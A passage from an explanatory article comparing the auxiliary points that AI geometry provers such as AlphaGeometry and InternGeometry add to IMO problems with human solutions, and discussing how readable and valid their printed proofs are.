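Olympiad solvers use the same device. Zhao and colleagues, who built a version of it into InternGeometry's engine, call the use of such overlapping points "a common trick used by human solvers". It is easier to explain than most machine constructions because X′ is defined to have the property that we hope to prove for X. A person can therefore see why to try X′ before knowing the rest of the proof.

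### Using the drawing

People usually look for auxiliary points in a drawing, while AlphaGeometry's model works only from text. GenesisGeo's model takes an image of the figure as well as the formal statement. It proposes points in a beam search with 512 beams, 32 candidates per beam and four rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also changed how the model adds several auxiliary points to a problem. About 90% of their training problems need only one, so the model has seen few inputs that list earlier auxiliary points. After accepting a point, the program therefore moves it into the problem statement and prompts the model for the next one. Each input then looks like a new problem with no auxiliary points yet.

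GenesisGeo solved 28 of the problems in IMO-AG-30 with text alone and 29 with images as well. On a larger set of 95 IMO problems, the number rose from 59 to 63. Zhu and colleagues conclude that diagrams provide useful cues. However, a model they trained only on examples with images solved 57 of the 95, two fewer than the model with text alone. The improvement appeared only when they trained on both kinds of example, so some of it may come from the mixture of tasks.

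Chervonyi and colleagues also tried giving a model images of the diagrams. This model did not solve more IMO problems by itself, but it proposed slightly different points and improved the full system when combined with other models. They suggest that olympiad diagrams may be too crowded for the model to read well. They also note that many contestants solve hard geometry problems by calculation, with little help from the diagram.

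### Agents that respond to the engine

A general language model can propose points without special training, though early attempts gained little. When Trinh and colleagues replaced their own model with GPT-4 and gave it detailed instructions, the system solved 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. *Euclid-Omni* reports modest gains from prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly on problems that need at most one construction. Those models are now old, and both experiments used them mainly to propose points in an otherwise similar search.

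InternGeometry gives its language model a larger role. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning in ordinary language and then gives a command. The command either adds a point or has the engine try to prove a statement, such as that two triangles are similar. The engine reports whether the command succeeded and which facts it has established, and the model uses this report in its next turn. An attempt can last 200 turns, so the program summarises older turns to keep the model's input short. It also rejects commands that repeat earlier ones.

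Proposing statements for the engine to prove helps the InternGeometry agent find points. The agent solves 44 of 50 IMO problems. It solved 35 when Zhao and colleagues let it add points but not propose statements, and 23 when they also removed its written reasoning. The agent learns about the figure from whether the engine can prove a statement, even when the statement adds no point. Zhao and colleagues compare this to how human experts probe a figure to find constructions.

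AlphaGeometry's model learns to imitate constructions in finished proofs. InternGeometry's model also begins with imitation, but then trains on generated problems, where it is rewarded for adding a point only if the attempt ends in a proof that uses the point. Its probabilities should therefore partly reflect which points have worked in its own attempts.

*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) presents OMNI-GEO, another system that links its learned and symbolic parts more closely. Its neural component proposes additions to the figure and helps decide which actions to try first, while a symbolic component applies the theorems. In HAGeo, by contrast, Duan and colleagues use rules to choose sets of points and rerun the engine for each set, with no learned ranking.

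InternGeometry still needs many attempts. Zhao and colleagues count a problem as solved if any one of 256 attempts succeeds. Each attempt can take up to 200 turns, so a problem can take up to 51,200 turns, each of which can include long written reasoning.

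## Which points does it add to olympiad problems, and what do humans add?

Three of the problems that AlphaGeometry solved were especially hard for contestants: Problem 6 of 2000, Problem 3 of 2015 and Problem 6 of 2019. Trinh and colleagues report that these three also needed AlphaGeometry's longest proofs. The 2015 problem is the best for comparison, because two programs added different points to it and people solve it in yet another way.

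### Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO

Let ABC be an acute triangle with AB > AC. Let Γ be the circle through A, B and C, H the point where the triangle's altitudes meet, F the foot of the altitude from A, and M the midpoint of BC. The point Q lies on Γ so that the angle HQA is 90 degrees, and the point K lies on Γ so that the angle HKQ is 90 degrees. The points A, B, C, K and Q are all different and lie on Γ in this order. The task is to prove that the circle through K, Q and H touches the circle through F, K and M.

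Both circles pass through K, and they touch there exactly when K and the two centres lie on one line. The version for the programs therefore includes the centres O₁ and O₂, and the goal is to prove that K, O₁ and O₂ lie on a line. It also includes O, the centre of Γ. The original problem mentions none of these points, so strictly speaking the human translators had already added three, and O₁ turns out to be very useful.

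AlphaGeometry adds three more points, all of them midpoints: Z of BH, X of CH, and Y of KM.

The first two lie on the nine-point circle. Shrinking the whole figure towards H to half its size moves each point to the midpoint between itself and H, so B moves to Z and C moves to X. Γ passes through B and C, so it shrinks to a circle through Z and X with half the radius, which is the nine-point circle. This circle also passes through the feet of the three altitudes. F, for example, is on it because the mirror image of H in BC lies on Γ, and F is halfway between H and that mirror image. The midpoints of the three sides complete the nine points.

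For example, if A = (0, 8), B = (−6, 0) and C = (4, 0), then H = (0, 3), F = (0, 0), M = (−1, 0), Z = (−3, 1.5) and X = (2, 1.5). F, M, Z and X are all at a squared distance of 7.8125 from (−0.5, 2.75), the centre of the nine-point circle.

The centre O₁ is on this circle too. Angle HKQ is a right angle, so HQ is a diameter of the circle through K, Q and H, and O₁ is the midpoint of HQ. Shrinking towards H therefore moves Q, which is on Γ, to O₁. In the example, Q = (1.5, 7.5) and O₁ = (0.75, 5.25).

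AlphaGeometry's engine doesn't know the nine-point circle by name, but with X and Z in the figure it can prove the part that matters. By the midpoint rule, ZO₁ is parallel to BQ, XO₁ to CQ, MX to BH, and MZ to CH. Writing s(AB) again for the direction of a line, the angle at O₁ is

s(O₁Z) − s(O₁X) = s(BQ) − s(CQ) = s(AB) − s(AC),

because Q and A are both on Γ. The angle at M is

s(MZ) − s(MX) = s(CH) − s(BH) = s(AB) − s(AC),

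because CH is perpendicular to AB and BH is perpendicular to AC. The two angles are equal, so M, O₁, X and Z lie on a circle.

This circle has a consequence that isn't obvious from the problem. Comparing the angles at M and Z over the chord O₁X gives

s(MO₁) − s(MX) = s(ZO₁) − s(ZX) = s(BQ) − s(BC) = s(AQ) − s(AC).

MX is parallel to BH and so perpendicular to AC, so MO₁ is perpendicular to AQ. HQ is also perpendicular to AQ and passes through O₁. HQ and MO₁ are therefore the same line, and M lies on HQ.

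The third midpoint, Y, is used for the other circle. O₂ is the centre of the circle through F, K and M, so the line O₂Y crosses the chord KM at a right angle, and the angle between O₂K and O₂Y equals the angle KFM. Y therefore lets the engine express the direction of O₂K, which is otherwise hard to derive from the rest of the figure, in terms of the lines KM, FK and BC.

So each point has a use, and X and Z even form the kind of matching pair that a person would draw. But a contestant might not see in advance why to consider them, since neither M nor Q has any visible connection to the midpoints of BH and CH.

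### One point instead of three

*Euclid-Omni* reports a different construction for the same problem. Its model adds one point P, where the line HQ meets Γ again.

P is the point opposite A on the circle Γ. Angle AQH is 90 degrees and P lies on line QH, so angle AQP is also 90 degrees. A 90-degree angle inscribed in a circle stands on a diameter, so AP is a diameter of Γ.

Olympiad solvers know this point well. Since AP is a diameter, BP is perpendicular to AB. CH is also perpendicular to AB, so BP and CH are parallel. Likewise, CP is parallel to BH, so BHCP is a parallelogram. Its diagonals bisect each other, so M, the midpoint of BC, is also the midpoint of HP. This immediately shows that M lies on the line HQ, which took a circle and two rounds of angle chasing to prove with AlphaGeometry's midpoints. In the numerical example, P = (−2, −3), and the midpoint of HP is M = (−1, 0).

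Anyone who has seen the parallelogram before has a reason to try P. The problem puts a right angle at Q on the circle, so it is natural to extend QH to the other end of the diameter. At least for a reader with some training, P is motivated in a way that X and Z are not.

The two models worked with different engines, so this example doesn't show that one chose better than the other. Since AlphaGeometry prunes its proofs, no two of X, Y and Z would have been enough for its engine. *Euclid-Omni* uses an engine with a larger and finer set of rules, which solves 16 of the IMO-AG-30 problems with no added points, while AlphaGeometry's solves 14. P alone might therefore not be enough for AlphaGeometry's engine. The full *Euclid-Omni* system solves 22 of the 30 problems and AlphaGeometry solves 25, so adding fewer points in one example doesn't make *Euclid-Omni* the stronger prover.

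### The human solution by inversion

The solution on AoPS Wiki's *2015 IMO Problems/Problem 3* begins with inversion, a transformation that turns some circles into lines. *Auto-Generated EGMO Solutions Treasury* (Chen, 2025), an olympiad coach's collection of worked solutions, also includes the problem in its chapter on inversion.

The problem needs an inversion centred at H. For a fixed positive number k, it sends each point P to the point P* on the line HP, on the other side of H, for which HP × HP* = k. A circle through H becomes a straight line, and any other circle becomes a circle. Two curves that touch at a point other than H still touch after the inversion.

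Let k be HA × HF, so that the inversion swaps A and F by definition. To show that it also swaps Q and M, let A′ be the point opposite A on Γ, and let D be the point where the altitude from A meets Γ again. The chords AD and QA′ meet at H, so the products of their segments are equal: HA × HD = HQ × HA′. D is the mirror image of H in BC, so HD is twice HF, and by the parallelogram HA′ is twice HM. Halving both sides gives HA × HF = HQ × HM. In the numerical example, both products are 15. The inversion also swaps Γ with the nine-point circle, which AoPS Wiki treats as known.

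The circle through K, Q and H becomes the line through K* and M, because it passes through H. The circle through F, K and M becomes the circle through A, K* and Q. We now have to prove that this line touches this circle, rather than that the two original circles touch each other.

One way to finish is as follows:

1. The triangles HKQ and HMK* are similar, so the angle HMK* is 90 degrees. K*M and AQ are both perpendicular to the line QM, so they are parallel.
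2. A line through K* parallel to the chord AQ touches the circle AK*Q exactly when K*A = K*Q. So this equality is all that remains.
3. Let N be the midpoint of AH. Since AQH is a right-angled triangle, N is equally far from A and Q.
4. M, N, O₁ and K* all lie on the nine-point circle. The angles NFM and O₁MK* are right angles, so MN and O₁K* are diameters. Two diameters are the diagonals of a rectangle, so NK* is parallel to O₁M and therefore perpendicular to AQ.
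5. N is equally far from A and Q, and NK* is perpendicular to AQ, so every point of this line is equally far from A and Q. That includes K*.

This argument also uses auxiliary points, K* and N, and it needs A′ if the reader asks why Q and M trade places. Counting A′, the person adds three points, as many as AlphaGeometry. But the person has a general reason for the main step. When a problem is about touching circles and many of them pass near one special point, inversion at that point is a standard thing to try, and K* then appears automatically as the image of K.

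### Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO

Let ABC be an acute triangle with AB and AC of different lengths. The circle with diameter BC meets sides AB and AC at M and N. Let O be the midpoint of BC. The bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. The task is to prove that the circles through B, M, R and through C, N, R have a common point on side BC.

A short human solution starts from OM = ON, which makes the bisector of angle MON the line of points equally far from M and N. By a standard fact about triangles, the bisector of the angle at A meets that line on the circle through A, M and N. The two bisectors meet at R, so A, M, R and N lie on one circle.

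The second part is Miquel's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about three circles in a triangle. Let P be the second point where the circle BMR meets the line BC. The circles through B, M, R, P and through A, M, R, N give

s(PR) − s(BC) = s(MR) − s(AB) = s(NR) − s(AC).

The first and last expressions are the angles at P and N over the chord CR. They are equal, so C, N, R and P lie on a circle, and P is the common point.

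For this problem, *Euclid-Omni*'s model adds the centre of the circle through A, M and N. This is equivalent to the human idea of considering the circle itself, but it is expressed as a point because the engine treats points as the basic objects and defines everything else through them.

AlphaGeometry adds two points that look much stranger. K is any point with KM = KN. L is the second point where the circles through A centred at K and O meet.

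L can be described more simply as the reflection of A in the line KO. K and O are each equidistant from M and N, so KO is the perpendicular bisector of MN. The two circles that meet at A and L are centred on this line, so their intersection points are mirror images in it.

This gives the same circle as before. A and L are mirror images, and so are M and N, so these four points lie on a circle. R is on the axis, so the reflection leaves it fixed and angle RLN equals angle RAM. Since AR bisects angle MAN, angle RLN also equals angle RAN, so A, L, R and N lie on a circle. M is on that circle too, so R lies on the circle through A, M and N.

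K can slide along the axis without changing L or anything else in the proof. The problem already contains another point on that axis, R, so L could have been defined as the second intersection of the circles through A with centres R and O. K is there only because the model used it to define L. Pruning can't remove K, because it deletes whole points but doesn't rewrite the definitions of the points that stay.

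The program's point is hard to follow partly because of how the program describes it. A reader who sees only "K such that KM = KN" is unlikely to guess the purpose, but may well find the idea attractive on hearing that L is the mirror image of A.

### A more general theorem

When AlphaGeometry traced its proof of this problem back to the premises, one of them turned out to be unused. Trinh and colleagues report that O doesn't have to be the midpoint of BC for P to lie on the line BC. They say the program discovered a more general version of the translated theorem, and Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reported it as a more general solution.

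The human solution shows the same thing. It uses O only once, where OM = ON puts R on the perpendicular bisector of MN. Miquel's theorem then applies to any R on the circle AMN, regardless of O. A person who checked where that solution uses each assumption would find the generalisation in a minute or so. The result is useful because the program makes this check on every proof and people often don't, but it doesn't depend on an unusual construction.

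As Trinh and colleagues note, the more general theorem doesn't guarantee that P lies between B and C, which the contest problem required. In the original figure, B, M, N and C lie on one circle, and comparing a few more angles shows that P lies on the bisector of the angle at A, which crosses BC between B and C. In the general theorem, O can move freely, so the four points need not share a circle and this argument fails.

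### Claims of superhuman creativity

Chervonyi and colleagues write that their geometry experts and IMO medallists consider many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions to exhibit "superhuman creativity". They don't say how many experts held this view or how the experts compared the solutions with human ones, but they describe the constructions for several problems, so readers can make their own comparisons. For one of these, Problem 4 of IMO 2024, AlphaGeometry2 adds a single point whose purpose readers can work out in some detail afterwards.

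In **Problem 3 of 2013**, the excircle of triangle ABC opposite A touches side BC at A₁, the excircle opposite B touches side CA at B₁, and the excircle opposite C touches side AB at C₁. The centre of the circle through A₁, B₁ and C₁ lies on the circle through A, B and C. The task is to prove that ABC has a right angle.

AlphaGeometry2 adds one point D, the midpoint of an arc of the circle ABC. Chervonyi and colleagues call this highly unconventional because it isn't symmetric. (They place D on the arc from A to C through B. The similar triangles that they list need the arc from A to B through C, and a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 confirms that only the second choice puts B, A₁, D and the excentre opposite A on one circle.)

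But D is a reasonable point to try. It is equally far from A and B because it is the midpoint of the arc between them. The lengths AB₁ and BA₁ are equal, a basic property of excircles, and the angles DAC and DBC are equal because they stand on the same chord. So the triangles DAB₁ and DBA₁ are congruent, and D is equally far from A₁ and B₁. The centre of the circle A₁B₁C₁, which the problem is about, is also equally far from A₁ and B₁. The official solution uses all three arc midpoints of this kind. AlphaGeometry2 uses fewer, but this type of point was already well known.

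In **Problem 3 of 2014**, the convex quadrilateral ABCD has right angles at B and D, and the line through A perpendicular to the diagonal BD meets it at H. S is a point on side AB and T is a point on side AD, placed so that H is inside triangle SCT, angle CHS is 90 degrees larger than angle CSB, and angle THC is 90 degrees larger than angle DTC. The task is to prove that line BD is tangent to the circle through T, S and H.

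This is one of the contest's hard geometry problems. AlphaGeometry2 adds four points to it, all mirror images. Three are the reflections of H in the lines AB, AD and ST.

The angle conditions explain the first two reflections. They mean that the circle through C, H and S has its centre on AB, and the circle through C, H and T has its centre on AD. Reflecting a circle in a line through its centre doesn't change it, so the image of H in AB lies on the first circle and the image in AD lies on the second. A solver who has found where the centres lie therefore gets an extra point on each circle, and with it more equal angles. The third reflection is in ST. S is then equally far from H and its images in AB and ST, and T is equally far from H and its images in AD and ST.

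The claim of novelty is stronger here for the proof as a whole. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, most contestants used ratios, trigonometry or inversion, whereas AlphaGeometry2 needs only a long angle chase. They were also surprised that it proves the more general result that the line from H to the centre of the circle TSH is perpendicular to BD, and that it uses the fact that H is on BD only in the last part of the proof.

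**Problem G7 from the 2009 shortlist.** The incentre of a triangle is the centre of the circle that touches its three sides. Let I be the incentre of triangle ABC, and let X, Y and Z be the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. Prove that if XYZ is equilateral, then ABC is equilateral too.

Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or by contradiction, and they had expected AlphaGeometry2 to fail. The official solution fits this description, since it works out lengths with the law of cosines. AlphaGeometry2 instead found a proof from angles and ratios, with 13 added points:

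- nine centres of circles, through B, X, C; A, Y, Z; B, I, X; A, I, Y; C, I, X; A, B, Z; A, C, Y; A, X, Z; and A, X, Y
- two mirror images, of I in the line BZ and of Z in the line BI
- two points that each form an equilateral triangle with I and Z

Chervonyi and colleagues say that most people would not construct these points, and that they seem very counter-intuitive at first. This seems right for the set as a whole, but most of the circle centres follow a pattern that olympiad students learn. If I is the incentre of triangle ABC, then the centre of the circle through B, I and C is the midpoint of the arc BC on the circle ABC. The same holds for any two corners of the triangle. Chen calls this "Fact 5" and uses it repeatedly.

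Here X is the incentre of BIC, so Fact 5 applies to the circles through B, X, C; B, I, X; and C, I, X. It also applies to the circles through A, C, Y and A, I, Y, because Y is the incentre of CIA, and to the circle through A, B, Z. AlphaGeometry2 uses the centres of these six circles, three from the first triangle, two from the second and one from the third. The three small triangles have nine such centres between them, and a person who thought of one would probably have drawn all nine to keep the figure symmetric.

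Reflecting Z in BI also makes sense, because the reflection must be X if ABC is equilateral, as the problem claims. The two points that form equilateral triangles are based on the only thing we know about XYZ, which is that it is equilateral. The circles through A and two of the points X, Y and Z remain hard to explain, as does the need for all 13 points together.

This is the best evidence of novelty among the published examples, because experts had looked for this kind of proof and didn't have one. But it doesn't support Chervonyi and colleagues' general remark that AlphaGeometry "is very efficient in constructing auxiliary points". AlphaGeometry2 also used 13 points for Problem 6 of 2008, where two are enough.

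Zhao and colleagues make the related claim that InternGeometry proposes constructions that don't appear in human solutions. This is hard to establish, because contestants and coaches have written many solutions to every IMO problem, many of them only in forum posts or in languages other than English, and a point can appear under a different description, as L did in the 2004 problem. A point can also be absent from human solutions because people don't need it, as the same problem shows.

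### Points in place of tools

Set side by side, the machine's constructions are much less exotic than the word "superhuman" suggests:

| Problem | Points that the program added | Ideas in human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, Problem 3 | AlphaGeometry: three midpoints; *Euclid-Omni*: the point opposite A | Inversion at H, the nine-point circle |
| 2004, Problem 1 | AlphaGeometry: a point on an axis and a mirror image; *Euclid-Omni*: the centre of a circle | The circle AMN, Miquel's theorem |
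| 2013, Problem 3 | AlphaGeometry2: one arc midpoint | Three arc midpoints |
| 2014, Problem 3 | AlphaGeometry2: four mirror images | Ratios, trigonometry, inversion |
| 2009 shortlist, G7 | AlphaGeometry2: 13 points, mostly centres of circles | Trigonometry, complex numbers, contradiction |

Nearly all the added points are midpoints, mirror images and centres of circles. This is partly because the training figures are built from a list of actions that people wrote, and partly because these points give the engine facts it can use. A midpoint gives parallel lines, a mirror image gives equal lengths and angles, and the centre of a circle gives several equal radii. The engine can use each of these directly in its rules for similar triangles and its table of angles.

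Unlike the left-hand column, the right-hand column has many entries that aren't points. Trinh and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry works with a much lower-level toolkit than people do. Chervonyi and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry2's engine lacks inversion, projective geometry and the radical axis. They say that two of the IMO problems it failed to solve, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, involve advanced techniques of this sort. They think the program could in principle solve such problems without them, but would need longer proofs and more auxiliary constructions. *Euclid-Omni* suggests adding inversion and projective geometry to its own engine, along with theorems such as those of Menelaus (about a line that crosses the three sides of a triangle) and Desargues (about two triangles whose matching corners lie on three lines through one point).

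The 2015 problem is an example of a program needing extra points where a person can use a theorem. A program could add K* as an ordinary point and use similar triangles to prove each fact about it that the argument needs. A person who knows inversion gets all those facts together, because inversion transforms every circle and point of contact at once.

Contestants who calculate with complex numbers, trigonometry or barycentric coordinates (which describe a point by three weights at the corners of a triangle) may add no points at all. Chervonyi and colleagues give Problem 6 of 2011 as an example of a very hard problem that these methods can solve. Trinh and colleagues point out that the languages of the geometry provers can't express such solutions.

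However, the machine doesn't always need to add an extra point when it lacks a tool. In Problem 4 of 2013, ABC is an acute triangle whose altitudes meet at H, W is a point on the side BC, and M and N are the feet of the altitudes from B and C. WX is a diameter of the circle through B, W and N, and WY is a diameter of the circle through C, W and M. The task is to prove that X, Y and H lie on a line.

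Chen's first solution adds P, the second point where the two circles meet. P also lies on the circle with diameter AH, so the angle APH is 90 degrees. The radical axis theorem, which says that the common chords of three circles meet at one point, shows that A, P and W are on a line, so PH is perpendicular to PW. PX and PY are also perpendicular to PW because WX and WY are diameters, so PX, PY and PH are the same line. Chen's second solution moves W along BC and compares two ways of following Y, which shows that it is enough to check the claim for two positions of W.

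AlphaGeometry2's engine solves this problem without adding any points, using angles and ratios among the points it already has. The human solution adds the point P, which is useful because of the radical axis theorem.

The engine alone also solves several problems that Chen places in the chapter on barycentric coordinates, including Problem 5 of 2004, Problem 1 of 2012 and Problem 4 of 2014. Chen's chapters follow a textbook and collect exercises for each technique, so the placement doesn't mean that people need barycentric coordinates to solve these problems. Still, a person's choice of an advanced method is a poor guide to whether the program will need to add anything.

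## Can a person read the resulting proofs?

Trinh and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry's proofs as "human-readable", which could mean two things. A proof is checkable if a reader can verify each step. It is intelligible if the reader can also understand its plan, including why each added point is there. The short proof about the isosceles triangle is both. AlphaGeometry's olympiad proofs are mostly checkable, with a few important exceptions, but some readers have found them very hard to understand as a whole.

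### What the reader sees

After a successful search, AlphaGeometry uses a simple template to turn the engine's facts into numbered lines of near-English. Its solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO starts by constructing the three midpoints, X of CH, Y of KM and Z of BH, and then takes 110 steps. Kuzniak and Vivier, in *À propos d’AlphaGeometry*, reprint all of them. Many are as simple as these:

- Step 29: BZ = FZ ⇒ ∠BFZ = ∠ZBF
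- Step 85: A, B, C, K are cyclic ⇒ ∠ACB = ∠AKB

Step 29 uses the theorem about the base angles of an isosceles triangle. In step 85, "cyclic" means the four points lie on a circle, so two angles over the same chord are equal. Anyone who remembers some school geometry can check both steps.

Step 23 takes more work. It combines eight premises (four about points that share a line, two about equal angles and two about parallel lines) to conclude that the angle between AB and MZ equals the angle between AC and MX. This is simply an equality between two right angles, because MZ is parallel to the altitude CH, which is perpendicular to AB, and MX is parallel to the altitude BH, which is perpendicular to AC.

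The reader can't easily see this, because the printed proof doesn't include the statement that CH is perpendicular to AB. It starts from the altitudes through A and B only, and steps 3 to 8 derive an equality of angles that is used in place of the third altitude. An olympiad student would use the theorem that all three altitudes meet at H.

The proof is also repetitive. Steps 5, 7, 27 and 47 have the same three premises, and all four mean that AF is perpendicular to BC. A person would mark the right angle in the figure once.

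The opening figure of AlphaGeometry's paper shows a version of this solution that Trinh and colleagues say they greatly shortened and edited for illustration, so readers who know only the figure haven't seen the proof as the program wrote it.

### Full marks from a coach

Trinh and colleagues gave AlphaGeometry's solutions for the 2000 and 2015 IMO to the coach of the USA's IMO team to evaluate. The coach has marked olympiads and written training books on geometry. They chose these years because AlphaGeometry had solved both geometry problems in each. The coach recommended full marks for all four solutions. At seven points per problem, AlphaGeometry would score 14 out of 42 in each year, enough for a medal.

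Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGeometry quotes Evan Chen, the coach whose collection of worked solutions came up earlier. Chen evaluated some of the proofs and called the output "verifiable and clean". He contrasted AlphaGeometry with a hypothetical program that solves every problem with coordinates and pages of tedious algebra. He said AlphaGeometry uses angles and similar triangles "just as students do".

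This is good evidence that the proofs are checkable. An experienced marker accepted every step of the 2015 solution and found no gap worth a point. It tells us less about whether they are intelligible, because a marker has to decide whether a solution is correct and complete, and an unexplained construction costs nothing if the rest of the argument works. Chen's remark compares the proofs with coordinate algebra, which sets a low bar for readability. (Trinh and colleagues do not name their coach, so these may be one person's opinions rather than two.)

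### Two readers who stopped at step 40

Kuzniak and Vivier, specialists in mathematics teaching at Université Paris Cité, prepared the 2015 solution, one of those that had received full marks, for a workshop. Reading it independently, they both gave up at step 40, so they handed out only the first 40 steps. The workshop participants soon gave up as well, having recognised a few properties but unable to see where the proof was heading.

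Step 40 reads: AO = BO and BO = CO ⇒ O is the circumcenter of ABC. The circumcentre of a triangle is the centre of the circle through its corners. The translated problem already defines O as that point, so the step derives something that was given. Kuzniak and Vivier say that the program makes many loops of this kind.

This happens because, as *Newclid* explains, the engine breaks every definition into elementary facts when it reads a problem, so it stores O as a point with certain equal distances. Step 41 applies a rule that has "O is the circumcenter of ABC" among its premises, so the printed proof first has to derive that fact from the distances. Steps 10, 11, 13, 15, 102 and 103 do the same for other points. Three of these steps prove that X, Y and Z are midpoints, although AlphaGeometry constructed them as midpoints.

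The proof is still correct. But people expect each line of a proof to add something new, so when a line repeats what the problem already stated, they may think they have lost track of the argument.

Where the constructions appear causes a similar difficulty. The proof introduces all three midpoints at the top, and Kuzniak and Vivier complain that it first uses Y at step 103. (In the text they reprint, it already uses Y at step 101.) A reader has to remember Y for a hundred steps without knowing what it is for. A human author would probably introduce Y at step 101, where its purpose is much easier to see.

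Kuzniak and Vivier make some mistakes in their article, such as treating GPT-4 as part of AlphaGeometry. Trinh and colleagues used GPT-4 only as a comparison and relied on their own model for the constructions. This mistake affects Kuzniak and Vivier's account of where X, Y and Z came from, but not their experience of reading the proof.

Steps 12, 14, 19, 20 and 30 of the proof all apply the theorem about midpoints and parallel lines, although two specialists say the proof doesn't use even elementary theorems like this one. They may have missed it because the printed lines give premises and a conclusion but not the name of the theorem that connects them.

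Kuzniak and Vivier agree with the American coach that the solution is mathematically correct, but they conclude that it is not very accessible to a human reader. Training may explain part of the difference in reaction. They point out that some olympiad training, including Chen's textbook, is built on chasing angles and recognising a large stock of standard figures. They looked for a transformation instead, and found a solution by inversion that takes about twenty steps. One of the official solutions also works by chasing angles and ratios, so this style is not unique to machines.

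The two readers and the workshop participants knew geometry and had set aside time to study the proof, but they could not finish it. This is not much evidence, and the problem is an extreme case.

### Are the angles in step 25 equal?

Kuzniak and Vivier also object to step 25, which concludes that the angles XMZ and XO₁Z are equal. They say the two angles instead add up to 180 degrees, because M and O₁ lie on opposite sides of the line XZ.

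They are right about ordinary angles. In the earlier numerical example, the angle at M is about 116.6 degrees and the angle at O₁ is about 63.4 degrees.

But AlphaGeometry uses directed angles. The turn from one line to the other goes one way at O₁ and the opposite way at M, so the directed angles are 63.4 and −116.6 degrees, which count as equal because they differ by 180 degrees. Step 25 is therefore correct, and AlphaGeometry can conclude in step 26 that M, O₁, X and Z lie on a circle without checking which side of XZ each point is on. Kuzniak and Vivier acknowledge that the supposed error is harmless, because the proof uses the equality only to obtain this circle.

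The misreading is understandable, though, because the angles are directed but the printed proof uses the ordinary angle sign and has no note about this. One sentence at the top would have been enough to make it clear.

### Does a longer proof mean a harder problem?

Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGeometry's low-level toolkit limits how readable its proofs are. The proofs on the olympiad test average about 50 steps, judging by their remark that a 200-step proof is four times as long as average.

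They also compared the length of each proof with contestants' average score on the problem. The three problems with the lowest scores needed the longest proofs, but among the easier problems, where contestants averaged more than 3.5 points out of 7, score and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

Three problems are too few to establish a general pattern. The result for the easier ones suggests that AlphaGeometry sometimes needs a long proof for a problem that people find fairly easy. This fits the 2015 proof, where several steps make up for a standard theorem that the engine didn't use.

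The number of steps is also a crude measure of how hard a proof is to read, because it counts every step equally, though step 29 takes a moment and step 23 may take several minutes. The total also varies by source, with Google DeepMind giving 109 steps for the 2015 solution rather than 110.

### A step that does not follow

According to Google DeepMind, a computer verified each of AlphaGeometry's olympiad solutions. Chen praised the proofs for having a structure that a machine can verify, unlike earlier AI solutions that needed people to check them. But Duan and colleagues found an invalid step in the published proof of Problem 1 from 2020.

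The mistake is in step 9. Its premises are that angles OPM and ONM are equal, that angles ODE and ONE are equal, that P, A and M lie on one line, and that A, Z, D and E lie on another. Its conclusion is that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ.

To see what is wrong, write s(AB) again for the direction of a line AB. The two equalities of angles become

s(OP) − s(PM) = s(ON) − s(NM)

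s(OD) − s(DE) = s(ON) − s(NE).

PM is the same line as AM, and DE is the same line as AZ, so the left-hand sides are the two angles in the conclusion. They are equal only if the right-hand sides are equal, which requires NM and NE to have the same direction. M, N and E must therefore lie on one line, which the proof has not shown.

The contest theorem is true, and M, N and E may well lie on a line in the figure, but the proof uses this without establishing it. A numerical check can easily miss such an error because it tests whether a step's conclusion holds in a particular drawing, and the conclusion can hold there without following from the premises.

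Duan and colleagues suggest that a mistake in AlphaGeometry's implementation may have caused the error. They credit the program with 24 solved problems instead of 25, and argue that people need to verify the final proofs by hand. An IMO gold medallist did this for HAGeo's solutions to the IMO-AG-30 problems.

The readable format helped here. The argument above takes a few lines and uses only step 9, whereas a person would find it almost impossible to spot an error in the polynomials of Wu's method. But somebody still has to read the proof carefully enough to find its errors. Step 9 looks a lot like step 23 of the 2015 proof, since both list several premises about lines and angles and end with an equality of angles. A tired reader could easily miss a bad step in a long series of these.

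### What the printed proof leaves out

Other difficulties come from what the proofs leave out. Van Doorn (2024) started a discussion of the system, titled *AlphaGeometry*, on a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check completely. Joseph Myers, who had written a Lean proof of an IMO geometry problem, said that most of his work had gone into side conditions, such as showing that two points are different, so that they determine a line, or that two lines aren't parallel, so that they cross. He found no intermediate results of this kind in AlphaGeometry's proofs.

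Julien Narboux gave the midpoint rule as an example in the same discussion. Its conclusion, that a line is parallel to BC, makes sense only if B and C are different points. Contestants usually leave out such conditions too, because they are obvious from the figure. But they aren't always obvious, and Myers recalled that contestants could lose points for omitting them in Problem 6 of 2023.

AlphaGeometry relies on its numerical copy of the figure for facts of this kind. Mirek Olšák, who wrote the earlier geometry program GeoLogic, commented that the proofs therefore can't be translated directly into formal mathematics. To check a proof, a person needs the right drawing as well as the text.

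In one case, a reader can't tell from the proof's text which diagram to draw. *Newclid* examines AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 2 of 2009, which adds a point D where two circles meet. Two circles can meet at two points, and the program picks one at random without recording its choice. If a reader draws the other point, step 11 is false for directed angles, and step 15 is false under any definition of an angle.

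The engine's rules involve no randomness, but the program chooses the coordinates of its drawing at random. A different drawing can change whether a triangle's corners run clockwise or anticlockwise, and some rules about similar triangles check this orientation internally. The engine can therefore produce different proofs of the same problem on different runs, even without the language model.

The program can also introduce mistakes when it turns a problem into English. In van Doorn's thread, Myers noticed that the published statement for one part of Problem 2 of 2002 defined two points, E and F, in identical words. Trinh replied that the solver's file was correct and that the errors seemed to come from generating the readable document, but a person who has only that document still has to work from the faulty statement.

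Myers had a more serious objection to the solution of this problem. Contestants had to prove that a point is the incentre of a triangle, using a given condition (that a certain angle is less than 120 degrees) to rule out an excentre. Those who didn't use it could get at most 6 of the 7 points. Trinh confirmed that the engine's rules can't express this inequality, so the translated version requires only a proof that the point is an incentre or an excentre. Heather Macbeth pointed out two more problems, from 2003 and 2004, where contestants had to prove an "if and only if" statement and the translation kept only one direction. A proof of one of these translated versions can be correct at every step and still establish less than the contest required.

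### Making the proofs easier to read

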